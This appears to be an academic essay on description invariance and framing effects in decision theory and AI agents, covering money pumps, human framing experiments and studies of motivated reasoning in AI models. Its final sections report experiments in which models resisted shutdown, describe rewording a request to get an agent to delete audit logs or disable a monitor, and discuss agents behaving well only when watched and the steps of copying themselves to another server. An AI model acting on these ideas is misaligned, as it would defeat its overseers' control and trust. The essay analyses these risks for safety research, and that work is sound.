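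Yudkowsky replied that a trader can exploit any gap in an agent's preferences. If the agent doesn't object to a swap in either direction, the trader will choose whichever direction helps complete a cycle. Once money pumps have established completeness and transitivity, he argued, the complete class theorem supplies the rest of the argument, and the combined result would be a coherence theorem. Thornley answered that his rule blocks the trader's swaps. Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that is neither coherent nor dominated. He noted that a rock isn't dominated, but only because it has no preferences.

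An agent that starts with the egg and the dollar might trade them for the album and stop. If the same agent starts with the album, it might trade it for the egg alone and stop. Both choices follow the rule, but no single ranking fits them both, because it would have to place the album at least as high as the egg plus a dollar, and the egg alone at least as high as the album. Now suppose a coin toss decides which situation arises. The agent then has an even chance of ending up with the album or the egg alone. If it refused both trades, it would have an even chance of the album or the egg plus a dollar, which is better. So the rule prevents waste within one series of trades but not across separate situations, unless the agent plans for all of them together.

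Bales suspects that the money pump against incompleteness succeeds when the aim is to model an AI's behaviour, whereas Thornley asks how the AI will decide. Within a single series of trades, it is hard to tell from the agent's behaviour how it decides. An onlooker who saw the agent swap the egg and dollar for the album, and then refuse the egg alone, could describe it as having a complete ranking with the album at the top.

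### Whether the rule protects a framing-sensitive agent

Thornley's rule would stop the $600 pump after the first $1 payment, when the agent has swapped the gamble for the sure option. Paying another $1 to swap back would leave the agent with the gamble minus $2. Under either wording, that is worse than keeping the original gamble without paying, which the agent has already turned down. The agent would therefore keep the sure option and finish with $199.

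But unlike in the egg case, the rule here requires the agent to act against its strict preference for the gamble when the trader uses the loss wording. Thornley's guarantee that this never happens assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive and don't change between offers, and a framing-sensitive agent's preferences don't meet these conditions.

The rule also works only if the agent recognises what it turned down. The agent recorded the option as "a 1/3 chance of keeping $600" and is now offered it as "a 2/3 chance of losing $600". If it compares the words, it will find no match and will pay. To apply the rule, it has to translate one description into the other, and an agent that does this reliably could have used canonicalisation from the start.

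Sometimes an agent can recognise an option without understanding its description. If the fund has a claim number, the agent can look it up and see that it has traded this claim before. A seller can defeat this check by selling the same goods under a new product code. A cruder rule, such as never paying twice to change one's mind on the same day, requires no recognition, but it also blocks useful trades. Any rule about past choices needs a record of them, which an agent that starts each session afresh doesn't have. A contributor to the online discussion *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* adds that giving the agent a memory may stop the money pump without settling whether the agent has a preference ordering over outcomes.

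### The limit set by computation

Recognising that two descriptions match can be much harder than subtracting 400 from 600. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, give an example with three yes-or-no facts, t₁, t₂ and t₃. One option pays out if

¬((¬t₁ ∧ ¬t₃) ∨ (¬t₂ ∧ ¬t₃)),

where ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". Another pays out if (t₁ ∧ t₂) ∨ t₃. The two are logically equivalent, but few people would see this at a glance.

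One can check whether two formulas about three facts are equivalent by trying all eight combinations of true and false. Each additional fact doubles the number of combinations, so 30 facts give more than a billion. A single combination on which the formulas differ proves that they aren't equivalent, but nobody knows how to give a short proof of equivalence in every case. The problem is coNP-complete, which means that a method that solved it in time bounded by a fixed power of the formulas' length would also lead to similarly fast methods for many other problems that appear intractable. Most researchers doubt that such a method exists.

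Not every invariant agent has to solve this problem. An agent that is certain of all the facts can insert them into each formula to see whether the ticket pays. But an agent that thinks every combination of facts is possible, and values a ticket at its full $1 exactly when the ticket is sure to pay, must identify every formula that is true in all combinations. This task is also coNP-complete.

An AI that cares at all about what computer programs do will value some programs differently just because they are written differently, however capable it becomes. This follows from Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, which states that no algorithm can decide a property of what programs do unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose an AI computes a value for every program and always gives the same value to programs that behave alike. If it valued one program at 5 and another at 7, then "has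 the value 5" would be a property of what programs do, and the AI could decide it, which contradicts the theorem. Such an AI must therefore give every program the same value, whatever the program does.

These results describe the worst case, and engineers often prove that two particular programs are equivalent. But the results still mean that an agent has to compromise somewhere. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a 2022 result by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can tractably make choices that comply with the rationality axioms. An agent with such a utility function can maximise it approximately and break the axioms, or obey the axioms and fail to maximise it even approximately. Bales mentions another option, representing the world more coarsely. An agent that reads a contract only for its price and delivery date can easily be invariant across rewordings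 of everything else, but it will miss the penalty clause.

### Choice over descriptions

Standard decision theory assumes that the agent knows which outcome each option gives in each state of the world. Blume and colleagues instead start from the text that describes an option, which they model as a small program. An option is either a basic act, such as "buy 100 shares of IBM", or an instruction of the form "if t then a else b", where t is a sentence that may be true or false and a and b are themselves options. The agent also has a theory, which is a list of the sentences it takes to be true in every state. These can include statements that two descriptions are equivalent.

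They illustrate the model with the comparison of surgery and radiation for lung cancer that Arrow also used.

| Of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after treatment / one year / five years | 90 / 68 / 34 | 100 / 77 / 22 |
| Dead by the end of treatment / one year / five years | 10 / 32 / 66 | 0 / 23 / 78 |

When respondents read the first row, 18% preferred radiation, but 44% did when they read the second. L(k) means "k of 100 patients are alive" at a given stage, and D(k) means "k of 100 are dead". The full description t₁ is built from L sentences, and t₂ from D sentences. In the survival version, the agent chooses between "if t₁ then surgery else a" and "if t₁ then radiation else a". Both options share a, so they differ only in the treatment. The mortality version replaces t₁ with t₂.

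The language itself does not connect L(90) with D(10). An agent whose theory lacks the connection can choose surgery given t₁ and radiation given t₂ without breaking any of the model's axioms. If its theory includes the rule that L(k) holds exactly when D(100 − k) does, those choices break at least one axiom. The main axiom, called cancellation, applies to two equally long lists of options that yield the same collection of results in every state. The agent may not rank every option in one list at least as high as its counterpart in the other and some option strictly higher. The agent must therefore be indifferent between any two options that its theory makes equivalent.

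Blume and colleagues prove that if an agent's preferences are complete and satisfy cancellation, it acts as if it maximised expected utility. The theorist constructs the relevant states and outcomes from those preferences. The result holds whether or not the agent sees that 90 survivors out of 100 means 10 deaths, so an expected utility maximiser can show framing effects. Evidence that an AI maximises expected utility would therefore not show that it is invariant, unless one also knew which equivalences it recognises. *Choice via AI* (2026) makes a related point in a different model, where an AI's choices can be consistent over the options as it interprets them but inconsistent over the options as given.

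Many equivalences depend on knowledge of the world rather than logic. Blume and colleagues mention a study in which people would pay more for insurance that covered hospital stays for "any disease or accident" than for insurance that covered them for any reason. They also model agents that miss logical equivalences, by allowing impossible states in which a sentence and its logical equivalent can differ in truth. They suggest measuring framing bias by the probability that the agent gives to states where one description is true and the other false, although the observer knows the two are equivalent.

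*Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021) extends the approach to the effects of an action. "Make the minimum wage $15" doesn't specify whether businesses close or people move into the state, so the agent has to fill in such effects. Two agents with the same values and beliefs may disagree about a policy because they fill them in differently. The model also allows an agent to react differently to a rule that every citizen must be paid at least $15 an hour and a rule that every business owner must pay at least that.

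*Sequential Language-based Decisions* (2023) extends Bjorndahl and Halpern's earlier work to plans with several steps. It defines a standard form for every plan, which lists what the plan does in each complete description of the world. Its version of cancellation then forces the agent to treat logically equivalent sentences alike. This is full canonicalisation, but the number of complete descriptions doubles with each basic fact, so 30 facts again produce a list of more than a billion entries.

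Recognizing that two descriptions are equivalent may not make an agent's choices invariant if the agent cares about the words themselves. In *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022) review experiments in which people chose between an equal division of money and an unequal one with a larger total. More people chose the larger total when the experimenters labelled it "more generous". Capraro and colleagues argue that people's utility depends partly on how an action is described. Someone with such preferences could know that two labels stand for the same payments and still prefer one of them.

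### Invariance at acceptable cost

A bounded agent can still aim to be invariant across the equivalences it can recognise with acceptable effort or expense. How much is acceptable depends on the stakes. In the $600 pump, a subtraction that takes almost no effort would prevent the loss, but paying a lawyer thousands of dollars to compare two versions of a $100 contract would be a waste.

This aim can't be stated as requiring equal values for any two descriptions whose equivalence is easy to check, because that would imply full invariance, which is computationally infeasible. The rules of logic can turn any formula into any equivalent one through small steps, such as replacing "not not p" with "p", and each step is easy to check. If an agent's values stayed exactly equal across every step, they would be equal for any two equivalent formulas, however many steps separate them.

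The requirement has to apply to pairs of descriptions that the agent meets in one decision, or can look up from an earlier one. If checking whether they describe the same option would take less effort than the mistake it might prevent would justify, the agent should check, and if they do, it should treat them alike. An agent can therefore meet the requirement even if it doesn't recognise that two long contracts are equivalent. It violates the requirement if it reads both versions of the disease problem, agrees that they describe the same two programmes, and still picks a different programme in each.

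## The argument that wording can justify a different choice

Some philosophers and psychologists think that an agent can respond to wording without making a mistake. Most of them accept description invariance but deny that typical framing effects violate it. The agent may not know that two descriptions refer to the same option, it may learn something from which description the speaker chose, or it may have no settled preference. Others go further and defend an agent that knows the descriptions refer to the same option and still ranks it differently under each.

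Fisher (2023), in *Description invariance*, starts with an agent that is perfectly rational and knows everything. Such an agent evaluates any object the same way under every description. It knows that "Cicero" and "Tully" name the same Roman orator, so it can't rate Cicero's oratory above Tully's. But a history student who doesn't know this might do so after admiring some speeches attributed to "Cicero" and finding others attributed to "Tully" dull. The student is ignorant rather than incoherent, so Fisher adds an exception for agents that don't know that two descriptions refer to the same object.

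That exception is too broad. Suppose a customer tries on a yellow dress without knowing that Givenchy, a prestigious brand, made it. She would rate its fit higher if the shop assistant called it "the Givenchy one" than if the assistant called it "the yellow one". She doesn't know that both descriptions refer to the same dress, but that doesn't justify the different ratings, because she has worn the dress and the brand gives her no further information about its fit. Fisher therefore requires the ignorance to be relevant. The agent must think that the descriptions might refer to different objects, and the difference between those objects would have to justify different evaluations. The student meets this condition, but the customer doesn't, and neither would a language model that had a whole essay in its context and gave the spelling a higher mark when told that a famous novelist wrote it.

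### Whether "200 saved" means "at least 200 saved"

An agent may also read more or less into a description than the experimenter intended. People rate a basketball player higher when told he "made 40%" of his shots than when told he "missed 60%", although both describe the same record. They may take these to mean "made at least 40%" and "missed at least 60%", in which case the first description allows for a better player than the second. Fisher revises the principle again so that it applies to descriptions as the agent interprets them at the time.

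Tversky and Kahneman proposed a test that would block this defence. Under their test, two descriptions are equivalent if the decision maker, on reflection, would see them as describing the same problem. Fisher rejects the test because seeing both descriptions together may change how a person reads each one. Someone who sees "made 40%" beside "missed 60%" will probably conclude that the figures are exact, but may not have read them that way when they saw only one. She grants that this is speculative. It is also hard to check by asking people, because they may be unable to report how they interpreted a phrase.

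An experimenter can instead remove the ambiguity. In the disease problem, the gain wording of the sure option doesn't mention the 400 people who die, and the loss wording doesn't mention the 200 who live. If readers take the stated numbers as minimums, so that at least 200 people live or at least 400 die, the sure option looks better than the gamble under gain wording and worse under loss wording. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, gave 1,697 US adults four choices each, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. Each participant saw only gain wording or only loss wording. DeKay varied whether the descriptions mentioned the good part of an option, the bad part, or both.

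| Descriptions | Chose the gamble, gain wording | Chose the gamble, loss wording | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: only the gamble described in full | 23.8% | 47.5% | 23.7 points |
| Both options described in full | 25.0% | 34.9% | 9.9 points |

A description such as "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved" accounts for all 600 people, so "200" can't mean "at least 200". The second row shows that completing the descriptions removes more than half of the gap but not all of it, so the "at least" reading is not the whole explanation. Earlier studies usually found no gap with complete descriptions, but they typically had fewer than 100 participants in that comparison. DeKay had 477, and the result replicates a finding in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (DeKay and Dou, 2024).

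DeKay suggests that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved". In the model that best fits this idea, the good part of the sure option scores +1 under gain wording and the bad part only −0.23, for an average of about +0.39. The two parts of the gamble score +1 and −1, for an average of zero. Under loss wording, the sure option averages about −0.39. In the standard problem, the sure option scores +1 under gain wording and −1 under loss wording, so the model predicts that complete descriptions will leave a framing effect about 39% as large. The observed effect is 42% as large. DeKay added this model after seeing the data, but the same scores also accounted for the remaining effect in the 2024 study.

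If DeKay is right, people respond to the tone of the words even when they have all the numbers. Reading the numbers as minimums ("at least") can't justify that part of the effect. Tests of AI agents could also use complete descriptions, since otherwise a framing gap may only show that the model read the numbers this way.

### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

Even when descriptions give exact numbers, a listener can learn something from which true description a speaker picks. McKenzie and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of equivalence. Descriptions are logically equivalent when each must be true if the other is. They are information equivalent when a listener can learn nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. "Half full" and "half empty" are logically equivalent, but speakers more often call a cup half empty if it used to be full.

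Listeners pick up on this habit. In one experiment that McKenzie and colleagues review, participants had a full cup and an empty cup in front of them. The experimenter asked them to pour water from one to the other and then put either a "half-empty" or a "half-full" cup on the edge of the table. Both cups now held the same amount, but participants asked for the half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had been full.

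Bayes' rule gives the size of the inference that a listener should draw. Write s and s′ for two possible backgrounds, such as "the cup was full" and "the cup was empty", and P(d | s) for the probability that the speaker uses description d when the background is s. Then

odds of s over s′ after hearing d = odds before × P(d | s) / P(d | s′).

Suppose speakers say "half empty" 60% of the time if the cup started full and 20% of the time if it started empty. A listener who began with even odds and hears "half empty" should think the cup is three times as likely to have started full as empty. If speakers used each description just as often whether the cup started full or empty, the listener would learn nothing from their choice, and the descriptions would be information equivalent.

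A 2017 study by Leong and colleagues, which McKenzie and colleagues also report, tested whether such inferences can produce a framing effect. One group read that the basketball player either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots, and rated him higher after reading "made". A second group read the same descriptions and guessed how well a typical player shoots. Those who read "made" guessed lower. A third group read the full description, "made 40% of his shots and missed 60%", along with a guess from someone in the second group. They rated the player higher if the guess came from someone who had read "made", even though everyone in the third group read the same description of him. In another experiment, participants who knew more about basketball showed a much smaller framing effect for the player, but not for a medical problem.

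Wording can also convey the speaker's opinion. People asked to describe a research team to a manager were more likely to mention its successes, rather than its failures, if the team was strong. A manager who gives a team more money after hearing about its 30 successes out of 50 may therefore be following an implicit recommendation. Neil Levy (2022) argues in *Framing provides reasons* that a frame can serve as testimony and that a rational agent takes testimony into account.

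This defence is well supported for attribute framing but not for the disease problem, as McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge. In that problem, the speaker describes either both programmes as gains or both as losses. The wording could justify a different choice only if speakers use gain wording in circumstances that favour the sure option over the gamble, and researchers haven't established that they do.

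### How finely to divide outcomes

The basketball player is also a problem for Fisher's principle. If a performance includes how it compares with other players', then "made" and "missed" suggest different performances, and the principle already allows different ratings. If it consists only of the proportion of shots made, the two phrases describe the same performance in what may be different contexts, and the principle wrongly rules out a sensible listener's different ratings. Fisher doesn't choose between these views, but adds an exception that works on both: an agent may evaluate the same object differently if it doesn't know that the context is the same, thinks the contexts might differ, and that difference would justify the different evaluations.

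One could avoid all these exceptions by counting the words as part of the option. Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, points out that if frames are among the objects of choice, one can accept rational framing effects without giving up the principle. But without some limit on which frames count, this can excuse any behaviour, as Gustafsson warned. In the earlier notation, this move replaces the option o(d) with the pair

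o*(d) = (o(d), d).

Two such pairs are identical only if their wording is identical, so the condition that o*(d) = o*(d′) implies v(d) = v(d′) holds for every agent, including one that loses $200 to the money pump.

Fisher's conditions avoid this result because a difference counts only if it would justify a different evaluation. An agent that knows everything about Cicero has no reason to treat his oratory under the name "Tully" as a separate object. But description invariance is then no longer a purely formal requirement, since somebody has to judge which differences matter. A useful test is whether the difference can be stated without mentioning the wording. "Typical players make fewer shots than this one" passes because it is a fact about basketball, even if a speaker's wording may reveal it. "This is the outcome that the seller called a loss" fails because it only restates the change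 in wording.

### Choices that preferences leave open

McKenzie and colleagues' other defence doesn't depend on hidden information. Suppose an agent scores apartments on location and size, and thinks a point of location is worth w points of size, where w is somewhere between 2 and 3, but has no more precise view. An apartment that scores 5 on both is worth 5w + 5, and one that scores 4 on location and 6 on size is worth 4w + 6. The first is better by w − 1, which is positive for every w between 2 and 3. If the second apartment's size score rises to 7.5, the difference becomes w − 2.5, which is positive for some of these weights and negative for others, so the agent's values don't rank the apartments. If it picks the first when an advertisement stresses location and the second when one stresses size, it hasn't chosen anything worse by its own values.

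An agent's preferences can also be incomplete because its values conflict. Jean-Paul Sartre wrote of a student in wartime France who was torn between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying to support his mother. Each duty was a reason for one option, but the student had no principle for deciding between the duties. Someone facing the disease problem could similarly want both to guarantee that some people live and to give everyone a chance of surviving. If gain wording brings the first aim to mind and loss wording brings the second, both resulting choices may be permissible.

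Two choices that are each permissible can still be worse together than another available pair. McKenzie and colleagues mention a demonstration by Kahneman and Tversky in which people choose first between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of $1,000, and then between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Many take the sure gain in the first and the gamble in the second. Together, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite choices give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case.

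McKenzie and colleagues doubt that such cases are common outside the laboratory. They add that people often make later choices consistent with an arbitrary first one, which protects them from costly inconsistency. Thornley's rule protects an artificial agent in much the same way. Incomplete preferences can therefore excuse a framing effect in a single choice, but not a series of choices that wastes money.

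### What people think of their own framing effects

Kahneman and Tversky supported invariance partly by reporting that people who violate it wish they didn't. McKenzie and colleagues found less support for invariance among their participants. In one experiment, participants read about a doctor who could tell a patient either that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick. A pie chart showed that these were the same result. Just over half thought it would be in the patient's interest to be influenced by the doctor's wording. Reading an argument for invariance, an argument that wording carries information, or both made no significant difference to their answers.

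In another experiment, participants rated ground beef under the labels "85% lean" and "15% fat", and 45% gave it different ratings. When participants saw the two versions side by side and could revise their answers, 15% changed one. After reading arguments on both sides, only 2% did. On average, participants then found it slightly more reasonable than before to rate the beef differently under the two labels.

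A third experiment used a slightly modified disease problem, and every participant answered both versions. The sure option attracted 71% under gain wording and 55% under loss wording. About 20% of participants showed a framing effect in their own two answers. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants gave an average rating of 0.4 for how reasonable it was to answer the two versions differently. The average was 1.3 among those who had shown the effect and 0.1 among the others. This time the argument against invariance was that one can reasonably look at the problem from several perspectives. Neither this argument nor the argument for invariance changed the ratings much.

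These figures from the disease problem cover only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension question about the arguments, and so followed them fairly well. The figures are evidence against the claim that everyone accepts invariance on reflection, but they don't show that invariance is mistaken, since people may also defend an answer because they have already given it. McKenzie and colleagues note that wording the arguments differently might have changed the results, and that a 2022 study by Nielsen and Rehbeck got rather different results with another method.

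### Agamemnon's two descriptions

In *Rational Framing Effects*, the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez (2022) defends some framing effects in agents who know that the different descriptions refer to the same act. He takes an example from Aeschylus, in which Agamemnon's fleet can't sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and prefers failing his ships and people to murdering his daughter. He also knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

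Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. They would form a cycle if people chose between bare outcomes, but he thinks people always choose between outcomes framed in some way. A frame makes one value salient and engages particular emotions. He argues that when a situation involves several values that the agent can't reduce to one, a rational response can be just as many-sided. He doesn't extend this defence to the disease problem. There, he thinks, the wording merely primes people to be cautious or bold, and they typically don't notice that the options are equivalent.

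Agamemnon still has to act, and his two preferences support opposite choices. He may have strong reasons on each side but no overall preference. Sher and McKenzie's commentary on the article places Bermúdez's cases within a wider criticism of completeness. Lau proposes reading the preferences as holding other things being equal, so that Agamemnon favours obeying a goddess and opposes killing his child but has not yet ranked an act that does both. On either reading, Agamemnon's dilemma is compatible with description invariance, because he has no overall ranking that changes with the description.

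Fisher (2022) objects in *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality* that Agamemnon knows both frames describe the same outcome, which undermines the claim that his preferences concern only framed outcomes. By contrast, Żuradzki (2022) argues in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons* that even many of the classic experiments may involve rational framing effects. Both papers were among 27 commentaries that Bermúdez responded to in *Frames and rationality* (2022).

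Bermúdez's most useful point for designing an AI agent may be that describing a decision in several ways can reveal values that are easy to miss under one description. An agent can do this and remain invariant. It could restate every serious decision in several ways, collect the considerations each version raises, and weigh them all together, whichever version it received first.

### Wording as evidence about the user

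A language model often has good reason to treat wording as evidence. Suppose one user writes that a retirement fund "still has 70% of its value" and another writes that it "has lost 30% of its value". The second user may be more worried about losses, and a person's tolerance for losses affects which investments suit them. An assistant that suggests a safer fund to the second user doesn't violate Fisher's final version of the principle because, for all the assistant knows, the users' situations differ in a relevant way, even though the fund is the same. Asking the users how much loss they can tolerate would be safer still, since the wording is weak evidence.

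The same reasoning is much weaker for an agent that responds to a seller's wording. If every seller advertises "95% on time" and none advertises "5% late", good and bad suppliers use the positive wording equally often. The ratio in Bayes' rule is then 1, and the agent learns nothing from the wording. A habit of trusting positive wording may work well for an assistant with sincere users, but it would let sellers manipulate a purchasing agent. A well-designed agent therefore has to consider who chose the words and why.

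Background beliefs can also lead an agent to different conclusions from the same evidence. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (August 2026), Yang gave four agents identical data under different labels. In the medical task, the agents analysed 20,000 synthetic health records and decided whether an exposure caused throat cancer. Yang labelled the exposure alcohol, a COVID-19 vaccine, or X. Before the experiment, all four agents had rated alcohol the most likely cause and the vaccine the least likely. Yang ran similar tasks on election fraud and on the chances of a military attack succeeding, for 1,800 runs in all.

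Three of the four agents consistently found that the exposure caused cancer when it was labelled alcohol, but not when it was labelled the vaccine. Across the three tasks, conclusions tended to shift toward the agents' earlier beliefs, which Yang calls a prior-aligned framing effect. This can be sound Bayesian reasoning, because an analyst should require more evidence for a surprising claim. Motivated reasoning, by contrast, means searching for, selecting or interpreting evidence in ways that favour the conclusion one already believes.

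To separate the two, Yang built a second medical dataset. In the first dataset, the exposure was harmful, and adjusting for clinic visits and medication use after the exposure would hide some of the harm. In the second, the exposure had no effect, and the same adjustment would create a false appearance of harm. The adjustment was a mistake in both. If an agent made it more often for vaccines because it believed that vaccines and alcohol act through different mechanisms, it should do so in both datasets. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each agent's preferred analysis included the mistake.

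| Agent | Harmful exposure: alcohol / vaccine | Harmless exposure: alcohol / vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% / 66% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% / 8% | 12% / 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% / 72% | 20% / 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

GLM-5.2 made the mistake more often for the vaccine when the mistake hid harm, and more often for alcohol when it created apparent harm. Gemini 3.5 Flash showed a smaller version of the same reversal. Claude Opus 4.8 often made the mistake for the vaccine in the first dataset but never in the second. Yang regards this as suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol often applied a fixed rule of analysis regardless of the intermediate results, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem.

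Clearer instructions also reduced the difference between the alcohol and vaccine runs. With the harmful exposure, GLM-5.2 found harm in 100% of alcohol runs and 12% of vaccine runs, a difference of 88 points. The difference fell to 72 points when Yang specified which causal effect to estimate, and to 54 when the instructions also identified the measurements taken after the exposure.

Yang's experiment shows that an agent's final answer may not be enough to tell whether its response to framing is justified. Researchers may also have to look at how the agent reached the answer, or change what it knows about the frame. The experiment isn't a strict test of description invariance, because "alcohol" and "vaccine" name different things.

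### Telling the agent that the wording is random

An experimenter can test the information defence by telling the agent that a coin toss decided the wording. Each description then has probability ½ whatever the background, so the ratio in Bayes' rule is 1 and the wording carries no information. Assigning wordings at random, as most framing experiments do, isn't enough on its own, because participants who don't know about it can reasonably interpret the wording as they would in conversation.

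For an AI agent, the test would compare the framing gap with and without this notice, using complete descriptions and many repeated runs. If the gap disappears once the agent knows about the coin, the agent was probably treating the wording as evidence. If the gap remains, and the agent understood and believed the notice, then information conveyed by the wording can't justify it. A model might have learned its reaction from human writing in which wording usually did carry information, but that wouldn't justify the reaction here. The same method would work on Yang's task, since an agent that knew a coin had decided whether to label the exposure "alcohol" or "vaccine" would have no reason to analyse the two versions differently.

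If the agent still chooses differently under the two wordings, incomplete preferences could excuse the difference. The experimenter can check by giving the agent one option and offering to swap it for the other for a small fee. Only an agent that prefers the other option has a clear reason to pay. Suppose the agent knows that a coin flip decided the wording, yet pays for the sure option under gain wording and for the gamble under loss wording. It then has opposite preferences about the same two options, and a trader can use the $600 money pump against it.

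## Is framing sensitivity a danger or a safeguard?

An agent that falls for the $600 pump loses its own money or its owner's. Views differ on whether it is also more dangerous to other people. One view is that framing sensitivity lets outsiders steer an agent and makes its behaviour hard to predict. Another is that an agent whose preferences change with the wording is too inconsistent to carry out a harmful plan.

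### Influence through wording

Suppose an agent carries out any proposed action that it values above some threshold. If the agent is invariant, the person proposing the action can't raise its value by rewording the proposal. If the agent is framing-sensitive, that person can look for the true description that scores highest, so the value that counts is

max v(d), taken over all the true descriptions d of the action.

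This maximum grows with the number of descriptions somebody tries. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 100 about 2.5. An agent that refuses to "delete the audit log" under most descriptions may agree to "free the storage used by old records", even though it can see that both phrases refer to the same files. The seller in the earlier examples wanted money, but the same method would work for someone who wants an agent to leak private data or switch off a monitor. Another AI agent could also use it if it writes the first one's task descriptions.

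Overseers could use the method too. They might stop a framing-sensitive agent from acting harmfully by describing its plan as a loss, which wouldn't work on an invariant agent. But overseers can usually offer new facts or instructions, and an invariant agent can still respond to those. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. Three of the most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. A prompt telling them to comply with shutdown requests cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found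 that resistance disappeared in three leading models once the prompt explained how to let the shutdown happen.

These changes aren't framing effects, because each prompt added an instruction or made an unclear one clearer. They suggest that overseers can often change what an agent does without relying on framing sensitivity.

### What a safety test covers

Developers test an agent in a sample of situations and infer how it will behave in others. If it does nothing harmful in 300 independent trials, they can be about 95% confident that its rate of harmful actions is below 1%, because an agent with a 1% rate would get through 300 trials without a failure only 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5% of the time. But this estimate applies only to situations like the ones they tested. If every trial called the request "routine maintenance", a framing-sensitive agent might behave differently when a user calls the same request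 "an emergency". Invariance would let developers extend a result from one wording to all equivalent wordings.

Description invariance wouldn't guarantee that good behaviour in a test carries over to real use. An agent might delete a database in a test because it knows that the records are fake, but refuse to delete a real one. Deleting real records is a different option from deleting fake ones, so the agent can treat them differently without violating description invariance.

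The reverse case is more worrying. An agent with aims its developers would reject has a reason to behave well while it thinks they are watching, so that they deploy it, and to misbehave afterwards. Such an agent could be perfectly invariant, because its chance of being caught differs between the test and real use, and that chance matters to its choice. This difference can be stated without mentioning how either situation is worded, so it belongs to the options themselves. Behaving differently in a test and in real use therefore breaks description invariance only if the two situations are the same in every respect that matters to the choice, including the consequences and the chance of detection.

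Wording can also be evidence about the agent's situation. A tidy prompt with round numbers and an invented company name looks like a test. If the agent behaves worse after a messier version convinces it that the situation is real, the new wording has changed its beliefs about what its action will do. To isolate framing sensitivity, a developer would have to compare wordings that the agent thinks are equally likely to come from a test. If its behaviour still differs, testing and training it on more varied prompts may help. But greater invariance won't fix an agent that misbehaves only when it thinks nobody is watching, because the problem is its aims.

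### Repairs that nobody chose

An agent that later removes its own framing effects could keep either of two conflicting preferences, since applying either one consistently would satisfy invariance. Suppose an agent accepts shutdown when its overseers call it "a pause for review" but resists when they call it "abandoning the task". It could become invariant by always accepting shutdown or by always resisting it. If it had ten independent conflicts of this kind, it could settle them in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and tests run before it settled them would show only that its preferences conflicted.

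In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that agents with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them, sometimes by a random procedure. They picture such an agent as two people, John and David, who share a pizza and accept a swap only if both prefer the new topping. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. John therefore vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If those are the only swaps on offer and they start with mushroom, they keep it, even though both prefer pepperoni.

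Both can gain by agreeing in advance that each will give up his veto with some probability. With suitable probabilities, they get anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often, and mushroom less often. Wentworth and Lorell don't establish which preferences would result when there are many gaps to fill, which they treat as a bargaining problem.

Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss framing, but one can extend their argument to it. The agent in the $600 pump resembles two people, one choosing under gain wording and the other under loss wording, each paying to undo what the other did. Both would save the fees if they tossed a coin once and followed the winner's preference from then on. In the shutdown example, that coin toss would permanently settle whether the agent resists its overseers.

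AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives a reason to expect milder repairs. Suppose a creature is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. If it becomes coherent, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start caring about something unrelated, such as riding a dolphin. Repaired agents should therefore resemble their former selves, with less conflict. This makes bizarre outcomes less likely, but it is not very reassuring in the shutdown example, where always accepting shutdown and always resisting it are both close to how the agent started. Developers would do better to find and settle such conflicts before the agent settles them itself.

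### The case for a divided agent

The safeguard view rests on another point from AI Impacts, that an agent has less effect if it sometimes works for an outcome and sometimes against it than if it does either consistently. For example, a company that cycles through three chief executives with different priorities will waste effort starting and cancelling projects, even if none of the executives tries to thwart the others.

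This matters for safety because the most harmful plans would probably take many steps. An agent that wanted to copy itself to another server might have to find a password, obtain computing power and hide the evidence, while new messages kept describing its situation in different ways. Suppose that at each step there is an independent 90% chance that the wording leads the agent to favour the plan. The chance that it favours the plan at all twenty steps is then 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%. If the chance at each step is 70%, the overall chance is less than one in a thousand. An agent that foresees this also has less reason to begin the plan.

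Framing sensitivity would also make it harder for copies of an agent to coordinate. A company may run thousands of copies of one model, each with its own instructions. If they all had the same aim under every description, they could work towards it without communicating, since each could predict what the others would do. Copies whose aims depended on their instructions might obstruct or report one another. Overseers could also describe a proposed action to several copies in different ways and examine it more closely if the copies disagree.

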